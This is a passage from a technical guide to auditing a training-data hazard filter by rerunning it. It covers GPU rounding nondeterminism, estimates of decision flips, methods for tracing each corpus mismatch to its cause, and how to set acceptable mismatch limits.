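| The rerun kept one more copy | 500 | 0 | 500 |
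| The original run kept one more copy | 350 | 350 | 0 |
| The document isn't in the raw corpus | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 10,462 | 9,962 | 10,100 |

Comparing documents by identifier would show 20,062 mismatches. All but 862 are swaps. The 12 documents with no source deserve attention first.

The auditor should run the blocklist on both copies in each swapped pair before dismissing the swaps. Suppose the result differs for 200 of the 9,600 pairs. If both runs chose their survivors at random, the developer's corpus should hold the copy that passes the blocklist in about 100 of them. The probability of 120 or more is about 0.3%, so a count that high would suggest that the developer's choice wasn't random. The test doesn't work if the two runs used different rules, such as newest first and oldest first, because newer copies of a page might regularly contain more listed terms.

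## Repeating the classifier's decisions on GPUs

After deduplication, the auditor runs the blocklist, which is easy to repeat exactly, and then the classifier. Even with the same text and weights, the classifier can give slightly different scores in the two runs, because GPUs round their arithmetic and the rounding can vary. If a document's score is close enough to the threshold, this difference causes a decision flip, meaning the pipeline keeps the document in one run and removes it in the other.

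### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of significant digits and round after every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1,008. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

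*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals. All were within 10⁻¹⁶ of the correct answer, but a classifier performs billions of additions per document and often stores the results much less precisely.

Float32, also called FP32, keeps about seven significant decimal digits. Float16 keeps about three, and bfloat16 keeps between two and three but can represent much larger numbers than float16. A tiny difference between two results can grow when the program rounds them to one of the shorter formats. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example in which 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 are added in two different orders. In float32 the totals differ by about 0.000002.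 Because they fall at a rounding boundary, rounding to float16 turns one into 23.391 and the other into 23.375, a difference about 8,000 times as large.

This happens constantly in language models. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) examined the machine instructions on an Nvidia A100 and found that most steps already compute sums in float32. The larger errors arise when each step rounds its result to 16 bits before passing it on.

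### Why the batch size changes a score

Thinking Machines showed that when a model is only reading or writing text, its results seldom vary because of the order in which a GPU finishes and adds up thousands of parallel calculations, although this is a common explanation. Some GPU operations add numbers in the order they arrive, but a model rarely needs them outside training. When the team repeated the same bfloat16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit.

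The order depends instead on the size of the batch. Suppose each score requires a sum of 1,000 products. With a large batch, the GPU has enough documents to keep all its cores busy, so each core computes a whole sum from start to finish. With a batch of one, this would leave most cores idle, so the software splits the sum into, say, four parts of 250, gives each part to a different core, and adds the four subtotals at the end. This adds the same numbers in a different order.

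A model that processes the same batch twice therefore gives the same scores, but the calculation isn't batch invariant, meaning a document can score differently in a batch of 8 than in a batch of 64. The Deep Ignorance classifier should behave the same way, because ModernBERT uses the same kinds of operations as the models in the post. An auditor can check this by scoring one batch twice and then scoring its documents one at a time.

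Two runs of a filter can easily use different batches. The auditor's GPU may have less memory, and the last batch in a file is usually smaller than the others. A run split across 80 GPUs also uses different batches from a run on eight. Many pipelines pad the shorter documents in a batch to the length of the longest, so one long paper changes the size of the calculation for every document in its batch. ModernBERT can avoid padding by joining documents end to end, but then the total number of tokens varies from batch to batch.

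Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because a trained classifier doesn't draw random numbers when it scores text. PyTorch's setting for deterministic algorithms makes results repeat exactly only when the batch has the same shape.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large language model set to always pick the most likely next token. This setting should produce the same answer every time, but the model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

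The team then wrote batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the GPU, and these add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the usual kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the team improved one of the batch-invariant kernels. Much of the extra time came from the attention step, which the team hadn't fully optimised. The slowdown for a classifier could be smaller, because it reads a document in one pass instead of generating text token by token.

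### What changes on a different GPU model

Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same result on another GPU model. Nvidia's software uses different kernels on different models, and the circuits that multiply matrices round differently from one generation to the next, in ways Nvidia doesn't document.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on three Nvidia GPU models, the A100, L40S and H100, by giving three language models questions from four mathematics and science tests. In bfloat16, 31% to 100% of the questions in each test produced different text on at least one pair of GPU models. An earlier method, LayerCast, reduced this to at most 0.51% by doing the calculations in float32.

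Cooper and colleagues then built ReproFuse, a set of float32 kernels that always add numbers in the same order on all three GPU models. In most tests, no answers differed. In the worst case, one answer differed (0.08%), and they traced this to the attention step on the H100, which ReproFuse doesn't control.

Some software can complicate an audit by trying several kernels when it starts and keeping the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search for nine typical calculations, it picked the same kernel on all three GPU models for only three of them. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for one of the nine, so the same machine can add numbers in a different order the next time the software starts. The developer should turn this search off or save its choices.

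The other trap is a format called TF32. Modern Nvidia GPUs can use it for calculations labeled float32, but TF32 rounds the inputs to about the precision of float16. Zhu and colleagues compared a language model's answers to medical, legal and financial questions with those from a true float32 run. With TF32, 2.0% to 3.8% of the answers differed. With true float32, at most 0.01% differed on any of the three GPU models they tested, one of which was from AMD. If a developer's log records float32, the auditor should therefore also check whether TF32 was switched on.

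### How often a yes-or-no decision changes

One changed token in a long answer can alter everything after it, but a hazard filter makes a single decision about each document, so results from long answers overstate the problem for a filter. The preprint *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured something closer to a filter's decisions. It used activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers inside a language model as it processes a text. Developers use them to detect things like deception or misuse.

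Khatri ran three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in each of the three number formats. The probes classified film reviews as positive or not and text messages as spam or not. Khatri then compared each probe's decisions on the same texts across runs.

| Format in both runs | Decisions that changed with the batch size |
|---|---|
| Bfloat16 | 0.143% |
| Float16 | 0.018% |
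| Float32 | None |

The first two figures are for probes that read the end of the input text. The float32 result also covers probes that read the model's generated text, for a total of 201,960 comparisons. The ratio between the two 16-bit formats makes sense because float16 has three more bits of precision than bfloat16, so its rounding steps are one-eighth as large.

Comparing only the overall results would have hidden most of the changes in individual decisions. At the end of the input, the probes' accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points when the batch size or format changed. The individual changes largely cancelled out, with about as many decisions going from yes to no as from no to yes.

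These rates may not carry over to a document filter. The texts were at most 128 tokens long, and a GPU scoring millions of documents would probably use bigger batches. The probes' task was also easy, with few texts near the boundary between yes and no. Khatri expects safety classifiers with stricter thresholds to be more sensitive.

Khatri found no flips in 201,960 comparisons, but by the 3/n rule the true flip rate could still be as high as 0.0015%. At that rate, about 120 of the 8.34 million annealing documents that the Deep Ignorance blocklist escalated would get a different decision. The rule assumes that the comparisons were independent, but Khatri tested several probes on the same texts, so the actual upper limit is higher.

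One of the models, Gemma-3-4B, failed completely in float16. Some of its internal numbers became too large for the format, and the results became "not a number" (NaN). Comparing NaN with a threshold gives false, so if a filter checked for "score above 0.0105", it would keep a document with a NaN score however hazardous it was. The auditor should count the NaNs in both runs before comparing anything else.

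### Filters that write a verdict or judge single tokens

Some filters ask a language model to read a document and write whether it is hazardous, and their decisions are harder to repeat. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size changed 0.14% of the probes' decisions but 2.1% of the first tokens that the language models generated. A probe chooses between two answers whose scores are usually far apart, whereas a language model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, and the top two often have nearly equal scores.

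The problem gets worse if the model explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. By the twentieth token, a quarter of Khatri's texts had diverged between the two runs. Probes that read that token changed their decision 12.9% of the time when the text differed, compared with 0.15% when it was the same. When Zhu and colleagues tested models on professional questions, bfloat16 changed 8% to 17% of the final answers.

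A developer can avoid much of this by having the program read the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the first token, instead of having the model generate text, and compare their ratio with a threshold. The language model then works as an ordinary classifier, with a score that the auditor can compare.

The prompt also has to be the same. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for one of their models inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of answers differed for that reason alone. An auditor who reran a filter with such a template a year later would change the prompt for every document.

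*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment on removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team compared several filters, including a small fine-tuned classifier and a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to flag harmful text. On a set of artificial test documents, the prompted model had an F1 score of 0.96 and the small classifier had 0.94, where 1 means no mistakes. The team used the small classifier alone because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, and using it only to recheck what the small classifier had flagged made the filter worse.

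With a threshold of 0.939, the filter lowered a model's accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing gives 25%. The team found no significant drop on other tests.

This filter would be easier to rerun than one based on written verdicts, but more of its decisions could flip than with the Deep Ignorance filter because it scores every document, not just those with blocklist terms. The team also started from a larger pool of documents so that the filtered and unfiltered training sets would be the same size. If the rerun removes a document that was originally kept, another may take its place, and the auditor would find two mismatches. The post doesn't give the number format, batch size or GPU model, so the developer would have to supply them.

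A filter can also judge each token separately and hide only the hazardous ones from the model. A flip then affects a few words instead of a whole document, but the rerun has to repeat far more decisions. If one token decision in 10,000 flips, independently of the others, a 2,500-token document has a 22% chance of containing at least one flip. If the pipeline deletes hidden tokens from the text, a flip also changes the document's content hash. The auditor should therefore count flipped tokens, because comparing whole documents would make a nearly perfect rerun look like a failure.

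### Estimating the number of flips

An auditor can estimate how many documents will flip by counting those with scores near the threshold and measuring how far a typical score moves between runs. The calculation is easier in log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), which the classifier computes before converting them to a score s between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and the Deep Ignorance threshold of 0.0105 has log-odds of about −4.55.

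Suppose a document's log-odds change by δ in the rerun. If δ is +0.01, the document flips from kept to removed if it was less than 0.01 below the threshold. If δ is −0.01, it flips from removed to kept if it was less than 0.01 above. In both cases, the documents that flip come from a band of width |δ|. If there are ρ documents per unit of log-odds near the threshold, the band contains ρ × |δ| of them. Averaging over all the changes gives

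expected flips ≈ ρ × mean |δ|

The published figures for the annealing set give a rough value for ρ. Removal rates of 4.96% at 0.0105 and 2.02% at 0.5 put about 2.62 million documents between the two thresholds, which are 4.55 units apart. If their scores are evenly spread in log-odds, ρ is about 576,000 documents per unit. With an assumed mean difference of 0.01 between runs, the estimate is

576,000 × 0.01 ≈ 5,760 flips

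That is about 0.07% of the 8.34 million escalated documents. At Khatri's rates, the classifier's decision would flip for about 11,900 of them in bfloat16 and about 1,500 in float16.

Assuming the scores are evenly spread probably makes the estimate too low. Another 3.92 million escalated documents scored below 0.0105. If most of them are within three units of the threshold, there are about 1.3 million per unit just below it, more than twice as many as the estimate assumes.

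The mean difference of 0.01 is also a guess, though a plausible one. Near −4.55, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.031 apart, so the mean would be 0.01 if about a third of the scores moved by one step. Cooper and colleagues measured a similar quantity, the change in the log-odds between a language model's two most likely tokens when the model runs on a different type of GPU. The table uses their median differences in place of the mean, so it gives only the likely scale.

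| Source of the difference | Change in log-odds | Estimated flips |
|---|---|---|
| Bfloat16 on different GPU models | 0.063 | 36,300 |
| Assumption in the example | 0.01 | 5,760 |
| Float32, A100 or L40S compared with H100 | 0.000036 | 21 |
| Float32, A100 compared with L40S | 0.000018 | 10 |

The number of flips falls in proportion to the rounding error and reaches zero only if the scores are identical. Cooper and colleagues tested the same reasoning on their language models. Across 18 combinations of model, test and method, the predicted share of answers that differed was typically about 1.5 times the measured share.

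Differences in log-odds can look deceptively small when converted to scores. A document with log-odds of −4.55 scores 0.01046, so the pipeline keeps it. If the log-odds rise to −4.54, the score is 0.01056 and the pipeline removes it. An auditor who treats scores within 0.001 of each other as equal would accept changes of almost 0.1 in log-odds, almost ten times the assumed difference of 0.01.

Judging long documents by their highest-scoring chunk doesn't change ρ in the example, because the published removal rates already count whole documents. But the auditor needs to measure the change in each document's highest score, not in every chunk's score. If one chunk is right at the threshold but another is far above it, the pipeline removes the document in both runs, so counting flipped chunks would overstate the number of flipped documents. If several chunks are almost tied for the highest score,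 their rounding errors partly offset each other, and the highest score moves a little less than a single chunk's would. The effect on the total is probably small, because the published compute figures suggest that escalated annealing documents average about 1,200 tokens, which fits easily into one 8,192-token chunk.

An auditor with access to the classifier doesn't need either assumption. The rerun scores every escalated document, so the auditor can count those within 0.1 of the threshold on either side and divide by 0.2 to get ρ. To find the mean difference, the auditor can score a few thousand of these documents at two batch sizes, and on two GPU models if the original run used a different one.

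### Remedies and their costs

The least resource-intensive remedy is to log the batches. The developer records which documents were in each batch, their order and the amount of padding, and the auditor feeds the classifier the same batches on the same GPU model. At eight bytes per document, the log for the escalated annealing documents would take about 67 MB. The software must also match. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens et al., 2026) describes a service that records the container digest, GPU model and driver version for every request so that someone else can repeat the request and compare the outputs byte by byte.

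The developer can also give every batch the same shape by padding all documents to one length and filling the last batch with blanks. With most software, a document's score should then stay the same whichever documents share its batch. Padding everything to 8,192 tokens would mean processing about seven times as many tokens in the annealing set, so it makes more sense to sort the documents into a few groups by length.

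Float32 almost eliminates flips without requiring a log, and it works fairly well across GPU models. Zhu and colleagues found that float32 made language models 4.2 to 13.1 times slower at generating text. Their method, HEAL, imitates float32 with pairs of 16-bit numbers. It takes 70% to 120% longer than bfloat16, and 0.06% to 0.10% of answers still differ from the float32 result. Plain float32 is practical for a small classifier. The arithmetic in the Deep Ignorance filter takes an estimated 38 GPU-hours. Thirteen times that is about 500 GPU-hours, compared with 2,880 for the original run.

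But float32 only helps if the original run used it. If an auditor reruns a bfloat16 filter in float32, rounding errors still affect the original decisions. In Khatri's tests, switching from bfloat16 to float32 changed 0.117% of decisions, close to the 0.143% that changed between two bfloat16 runs with different batch sizes. Batch-invariant kernels also only help if the developer used them in the original run and the auditor has the same kernels and GPU model.

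Archived scores let the auditor recognise flips, though they don't prevent them. The developer saves each document's highest score before the pipeline compares it with the threshold. For the escalated annealing documents, these scores take up only 33 MB. If the two runs disagree about a document, the auditor can see whether its score moved by 0.01 or by 3. The saved scores are the developer's claims, so the auditor still has to recompute them. A dishonest developer could also change a few scores by less than the normal rounding error to keep documents that were just above the threshold.

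Srivastava and colleagues developed a more exact method for checking how a model was trained. The developer and the auditor both calculate each layer in 64-bit precision and round the result to 32 bits, which usually removes the differences between their GPUs. Occasionally a value is so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds it up and the other rounds it down. The developer therefore logs the rounding direction whenever a value is near a midpoint, and the auditor copies it if their own GPU would have rounded the other way.

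With this method, three different Nvidia GPU models produced identical weights for an image classifier and for the small language model GPT-2. Rounding without the log didn't work. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor, who needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per training step.

The size of the log is the main obstacle to using this for a filter. One GPT-2 training step covered 512 tokens and produced about 20 MB of log. A classifier needs only the forward pass. If the forward pass produced half of that log, a classifier would need about 20 KB per token. The Deep Ignorance classifier read roughly 10 billion tokens from the annealing set, so its log would take about 200 TB, and probably more because ModernBERT-Large is bigger than GPT-2. Logging only the documents that scored within 0.1 of the threshold would reduce this to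 about 3 TB.

| Remedy | Reported result | Cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged batches | 1,000 identical repeats of one multiplication (Thinking Machines) | About 67 MB | Needs the same GPU model and software |
| Float32 | No changes in 201,960 decisions (Khatri) | Text generation 4.2 to 13.1 times slower (Zhu and colleagues) | Original run must use it too |
| Batch-invariant kernels | One answer instead of 80 (Thinking Machines) | 1.6 to 2.1 times as long | Needs the same GPU model, and original run must use them too |
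| Fixed-order float32 kernels | At most 0.08% of questions differ across three GPU models (Cooper and colleagues) | 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast | Don't control the attention step |
| Archived scores | Show how far each score moved | About 33 MB | Don't prevent flips |
| Logged rounding | Identical training on three GPU models (Srivastava and colleagues) | 1.2 to 1.7 times as long, and a very large log | Tested only on training |

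A developer planning a new filter should use float32 with TF32 switched off, fix the batch shapes and save the scores. These steps require few extra resources and leave very few flips to explain, even if the auditor has different GPUs. For an older bfloat16 run, rerunning the logged batches is the best option if they still exist and the auditor can get the same GPU model. Otherwise the auditor has to accept some flips, and should estimate their number from the rerun's scores before looking at the developer's decisions.

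## Tracing each difference to its cause

After the rerun, the auditor will probably have a long list of documents that appear in only one of the two filtered corpora. Most will have harmless causes, such as a deleted web page or a rounding error. The auditor still has to explain each difference, because a few hundred hazardous papers that someone deliberately put back would barely change the total.

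### Matching the two corpora

The auditor matches the documents in three passes, each working on what the previous pass left over.

The first pass pairs documents from the two outputs by source identifier. For a web page, this should be the file name and offset of the archived copy, because one address can have many captures. If the content hashes in a pair are the same, the documents match. If the hashes differ, both runs kept the document but with different text, and the auditor sets the pair aside for testing.

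The second pass compares content hashes to find exact copies with different identifiers. The third uses the MinHash signatures from deduplication to find near-duplicates among the remaining texts. A near-duplicate doesn't count as a match, but it suggests that the two runs kept different copies of the same text.

The replacement documents that O'Brien and colleagues added for the weak filter could put the same text in the corpus twice, so the auditor should pair each copy only once.

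The auditor then lists the extra and missing documents separately.

### Changing one factor at a time

For each difference, the auditor checks the stage manifests in order to find the first stage where the two runs disagree, then reruns that stage on the developer's saved input.

The auditor should first run the stage twice with nothing changed. Khatri did this with the activation probes, repeating all 7,776 evaluations on the same stored data. Every accuracy figure was identical, so any differences between configurations had to come from how the language models had run. If the two runs of a filtering stage produce different outputs, the auditor has to measure that variation before testing anything else.

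Next, the auditor changes one factor, such as the library version, seed, batch size or GPU, and changes it back before trying another. In Khatri's study, two factors changed at once for two of the language models. These models were too large to run in float32 on the GPU used for the other tests, so Khatri ran them on a different type of GPU and couldn't tell whether any difference between their float32 and 16-bit results came from the number format or the GPU.

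If the log doesn't give a software version, the date of the run may help. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) rebuilt old Android apps from an app store that hadn't recorded which operating system it used for each one, so they inferred the system from the publication date. When they checked 34 failed apps by hand and set the version explicitly, 20 of them built, mostly apps published around the time of an upgrade.

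The auditor can find which version changed the result by repeatedly halving the list of versions. If the old result appears with the first of 60 releases and the new result with the last, the auditor tests one in the middle, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats, which takes at most six tests. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) used this method after the share of Python packages they could rebuild identically fell to 6% in one snapshot of a software collection. They traced the fall to an update of pip, Python's package installer.

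Sometimes a difference disappears only when two settings change together. If no single change works, the auditor should restore all the original settings at once and then undo them one by one.

For the classifier, these tests need only the differing documents and a random sample of matching ones. The matching documents are included to check whether a change that removes the known differences also creates new ones. Scoring 6,000 documents would take less than half a GPU-hour at the original run's pace.

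### The test for each cause

| Cause | What the auditor has to show |
|---|---|
| Lost source | No archived record has a text that matches the hash in the raw manifest |
| Extraction change | The old extractor, run on the same page, produces the developer's exact text |
| Survivor swap | Each run kept a document from the same cluster of near-duplicates |
| Decision flip | The text is identical and the score is close to the threshold |
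| Unexplained | None of these tests succeeds |

Before calling a source lost, the auditor should also search the developer's filtered corpus, which may still hold the text.

An extraction test is valid only if both runs started from the same page. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) examines 268 pairs of compiled Java files. An earlier comparison of software builds had wrongly assumed that the two files in each pair came from the same source code. Similarly, an auditor who compares two captures of a page could blame the extractor for an edit by the page's owner.

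Before accepting a survivor swap as harmless, the auditor still has to check that both copies get the same result from the hazard filters.

For a decision flip, the auditor has to measure how near a score must be to the threshold to count as close. If changing the batch size moved no score by more than 0.06 in log-odds and the threshold were 0.0105, only documents that score between about 0.0099 and 0.0111 in the rerun would count. The flips should also go in both directions about equally often, as they did in Khatri's tests.

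### When two causes fit

Categories of difference often overlap. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) classifies the causes of differences in 954 comparisons of Docker images, a common type of software container. All of the comparisons had differences in file metadata, 78% in file order and 43% in system logs. This overlap is fine for a survey, but an auditor has to count each document once.

If a page's extracted text changed slightly and its score is close to the threshold, the auditor can score the page four times, once for each combination of extractor (old or new) and batch (original or new).

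The difference comes from extraction if only the old extractor restores the developer's decision, and from rounding if only the original batches do. If either change alone restores the decision, or if both are needed, the auditor should attribute the difference to extraction, the earlier stage, and note rounding as the second cause. If the old extractor no longer exists, the auditor can't run the tests, and the difference stays unexplained.

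### An invented example

This example audit uses the published total of 89,061,637 documents for the annealing set, and all its other results are invented. It assumes that the developer did its own text extraction and deduplication and logged which replacement documents it drew.

The two runs differ on 250,000 documents, or 0.28% of the set.

| Cause | Extra documents | Missing documents | Total |
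|---|---|---|---|
| Lost source | 180,000 | 0 | 180,000 |
| Survivor swap | 26,000 | 26,000 | 52,000 |
| Extraction change | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Decision flip | 2,905 | 2,855 | 5,760 |
| Unexplained | 210 | 30 | 240 |
| Total | 215,115 | 34,885 | 250,000 |

The developer deleted the 180,000 lost documents from both its raw and filtered copies after publishers complained, and only their manifest entries remain. The auditor moves these documents to the untested group because their hashes are in the raw manifest, which the developer committed before the deletions. Lost documents that the original run filtered out are in neither output and therefore not in the table, so the auditor has to count them from the raw manifest.

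Lost inputs are also the main reason software rebuilds fail. Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions. About 16% failed, and missing dependencies caused 76% of those failures. Of the versions they did rebuild, 94% were identical to the originals.

The 52,000 swaps come from 26,000 clusters, each with one extra and one missing document. The extraction changes affect 6,000 pages that both runs kept. The auditor's extractor was set to include readers' comments, and turning that setting off reproduces the developer's text exactly.

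The number of flips equals the earlier estimate for an average shift of 0.01 in log-odds. The flips also look random in direction. If each were equally likely to go either way, the number of extra documents would typically be within about 38 of 2,880, and it is 2,905.

That leaves 240 documents, few enough for the auditor to read them all. They fall into three groups.

| Documents | What the auditor finds | Records that would settle it |
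|---|---|---|
| 150 extra | Same text in both runs, but the rerun scores them above 0.5 | Original scores, blocklist manifest and any list of manual exceptions |
| 60 extra | No entry in the raw manifest | Download logs and dated file lists from before the audit |
| 30 missing | Passed both filters in the rerun, and all came from one input file | Error log for that file and the developer's deletion requests |

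Rounding can't explain the first group. A score of 0.5 is 4.55 units of log-odds above the threshold, or 455 times the average shift. The developer's saved scores would narrow down the possibilities:

- If the original score was also high, the classifier flagged the document and something put it back later, such as a manual exception or a script that merged in another dataset.
- If the score was "not a number", the filter may have kept the document by mistake. Rerunning it in the original number format should produce the same error.
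- If the score was low, the classifier may have read only part of the document. The auditor can test this with the original tokenizer settings.
- If there is no score, the document may never have reached the classifier, and the blocklist manifest should show why.

The auditor should also check whether the 150 documents share a subject or source. Scientific papers make up about 35% of the annealing set, but a biology blocklist escalates them more often than most other text, so the auditor should compare the papers' share of the 150 with their share of all the documents the classifier removed.

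The 60 documents without a source could come from a dataset that the developer forgot to list. If the developer now produces that dataset, the auditor needs a record of its hash dated before the audit began, because anyone could have assembled a file containing those documents since then.

In the invented audit, the 30 missing documents all came from one file, so a crashed program probably explains the loss. The error log should show whether the program stopped partway through that file. Amiri and colleagues also used patterns in the errors to help explain why 122,286 records in their chemistry corpus were incomplete. The errors always occurred in the same few combinations, and the source records showed that the papers' abstracts were missing, damaged or too short.

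### Comparison tools from software

Developers can easily tell from checksums that two builds of a program differ, but *Reproducible Builds* (2021) notes that the reason can be extremely hard to find. The Reproducible Builds project therefore develops diffoscope, a program that compares two files or folders. It unpacks nested archives, converts many binary formats into readable text and shows what differs. It can also pair renamed files by their similarity, much like the third matching pass.

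The differing lines often suggest a cause. When Nanni and colleagues used diffoscope on rebuilt apps that didn't match, one contained extra code, probably from a different version of a library. Others contained code that only some versions of the Java compiler add. An auditor could use diffoscope the same way on the 6,000 pages in the example, where it would show that only one version includes readers' comments.

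Diffoscope wouldn't help with most of the other differences. An extra document often has no counterpart to compare it with, and a decision flip leaves the text unchanged, so the evidence is in the manifests and scores. Diffoscope's reports can also be very large. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) describes 12,283 comparisons of Java files, with a median report size of 102 KB and a maximum of 3.40 GB. The auditor should match the hashes first and run diffoscope only on pairs whose text changed.

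Even a detailed report may not reveal the cause of a difference. Malka and colleagues searched 86,476 diffoscope reports for signs of four common problems, such as a build date saved in a file. They found at least one of the four in only 19.7% of the packages. An auditor can do better by rerunning a stage to test a suspected cause, but an unexplained difference still doesn't mean that someone tampered with the corpus.

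### Can the developer explain everything away?

A developer can suggest a harmless cause for almost any difference, such as a page that disappeared, an old library that worked differently, or a GPU that rounded a number the other way. If the auditor accepts every plausible suggestion, almost nothing will be left in the unexplained group.

Some software researchers have proposed "accountable builds", which allow differences that someone can explain. For a hazard filter, the auditor should accept an explanation only after reproducing the difference with the tests above.

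A dishonest developer could still try hundreds of settings until one happened to keep the disputed documents. The auditor can guard against this by applying the proposed setting to documents on which the two runs agreed. Suppose the developer says that the classifier read only the first 512 tokens, and this does explain the 150 high-scoring documents. If the same limit changes 300 decisions in a sample of 10,000 documents on which the runs agreed, the original run almost certainly didn't use it. The setting should also appear in a record from the time of the run.

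Without a batch log, the auditor can't reproduce each flipped decision. The auditor can still check whether changing the batch size flips about as many decisions as differed between the original run and the rerun, with scores equally close to the threshold. If it does, few restored documents could be hidden among those differences.

Lost sources are a more serious weakness because no experiment can test a deleted document. The example also has 750 times as many lost documents as unexplained ones. The auditor should ask for the deletion requests and check that they cover the lost documents. If a publisher asked for a whole website to be removed, all its pages should be missing. If the missing pages are mainly ones that the blocklist had escalated, the request doesn't explain the loss.

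## Deciding what mismatch rate counts as failure

Once the auditor has traced the differences between the two runs, they have to decide whether the developer passes. The obvious rule, a single limit on the mismatch rate, can be too lenient even when the limit is as low as 0.01% of all documents. That limit would allow about 41,000 mismatches among the 409,935,485 documents in the Deep Ignorance pretraining set. The WMDP-Bio Forget set, the collection of biology papers from which O'Brien and colleagues built their filter, contains only 24,453 papers, so a developer could put all of them back into the corpus and still pass.

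A single mismatch rate also gives every difference the same weight. The rate would be the same whether the 41,000 differences were virology papers that had bypassed the filter or swapped copies of news stories.

### The choice of total

The mismatch rate depends on which total the mismatches are divided by. The hypothetical audit of the annealing set ended with 5,760 decision flips and 240 unexplained documents, and the table divides each count by three possible totals.

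| Total | Documents | 5,760 flips | 240 unexplained documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and annealing sets together | 498,997,122 | 0.0012% | 0.00005% |
| Annealing set | 89,061,637 | 0.0065% | 0.00027% |
| Escalated annealing documents | 8.34 million | 0.069% | 0.0029% |

With a limit of 0.01%, the rerun passes if the auditor divides the number of flips by the size of the annealing set, but fails if the auditor divides it by the number of escalated documents. A developer could also lower the rate by adding millions of recipes and sports reports to the raw corpus. Few would reach the classifier, so they would enlarge the total without adding flips.

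The denominator should therefore include only the items the stage could have decided either way, which are the escalated documents for the classifier and the clusters for deduplication. The auditor should also give the count beside every rate, because a reader can't tell from "0.00027%" that the mismatched documents are few enough to read.

### Where zero is a fair limit

Under the strictest rule, the developer fails if the rerun's output differs in any way from the original. This is fair for any stage where the same input always gives the same output.

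| What the auditor checks | When zero is fair |
|---|---|
| Every filtered document has an entry in the raw manifest | Always |
| Extraction and chunking | With the same software versions and settings |
| Deduplication | If the developer saved the seeds, file order and shards |
| Blocklist | With the original list and text preparation |
| Classifier | With the logged batches or batch-invariant kernels, on the same GPU model and software |

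In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) present a way to check that a company ran the language model it claims to run. They note that batch-invariant kernels make this simple when the hardware and software are the same, because the verifier can run the model once and check that the results are identical. The rounding log of Srivastava and colleagues could make it fair to require zero mismatches across different types of GPU too, but their largest model had 117 million parameters, less than a third as many as the Deep Ignorance classifier.

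Without such measures, a limit of zero flips would fail honest developers. If flips are independent and the expected number is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). Even with float32, the estimate was 10 flips between two different GPU models, and at that rate an honest developer would pass about once in 22,000 audits. To pass 95% of the time, the developer would need λ to be about 0.05 or less.

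### Fixed percentages and financial audits

A small fixed percentage allows for some noise, but the right limit depends on how the developer ran the classifier. A limit of 0.01% of the escalated annealing documents allows 834 differences. An honest developer who used bfloat16 and had 5,760 flips would fail, while a developer who used float32 and had 10 flips from noise could hide more than 800 restored documents.

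Financial auditors use fixed percentages. To test a control, such as the rule that a manager approves every payment, they count the missing approvals in a sample of payments. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company audits, calls the highest acceptable share the tolerable rate. An auditor who relies heavily on the control might choose 5% or less, and one who also has evidence from other tests might choose 10% or more.

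Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed six large audit firms for *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015). The five that gave figures used tolerable rates of 5% to 10% and usually planned for no deviations in the sample. Christensen et al. calculate that typical policies lead to samples of only 22 to 59 items.

A 5% mismatch rate would allow about 417,000 differences among the escalated annealing documents. Accountants can accept that rate for missing approvals because a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper, so errors in the accounts should be rarer than missing approvals. All six firms also require or encourage their staff to check every item large enough to matter by itself. An extra document with a high hazard score is more like one of those large items than like a missing approval, so the auditor should examine every such document.

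There may be no established mismatch rate for training data. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI systems that write code, reports that no security standard is widely adopted for their training corpora, so developers have to trust their data suppliers or devise their own checks, which are often inconsistent. The survey doesn't cover reruns of hazard filters. Unless a law or contract sets a rate for the developer, the auditor has to choose one and justify it.

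### Measuring how much honest runs differ

The auditor can measure how much the output varies between honest runs instead of picking a percentage. Karvonen and colleagues do this to check companies that sell access to language models. Such a company could save money by secretly running a cheaper version of a model, such as one with its weights rounded to 4 bits.

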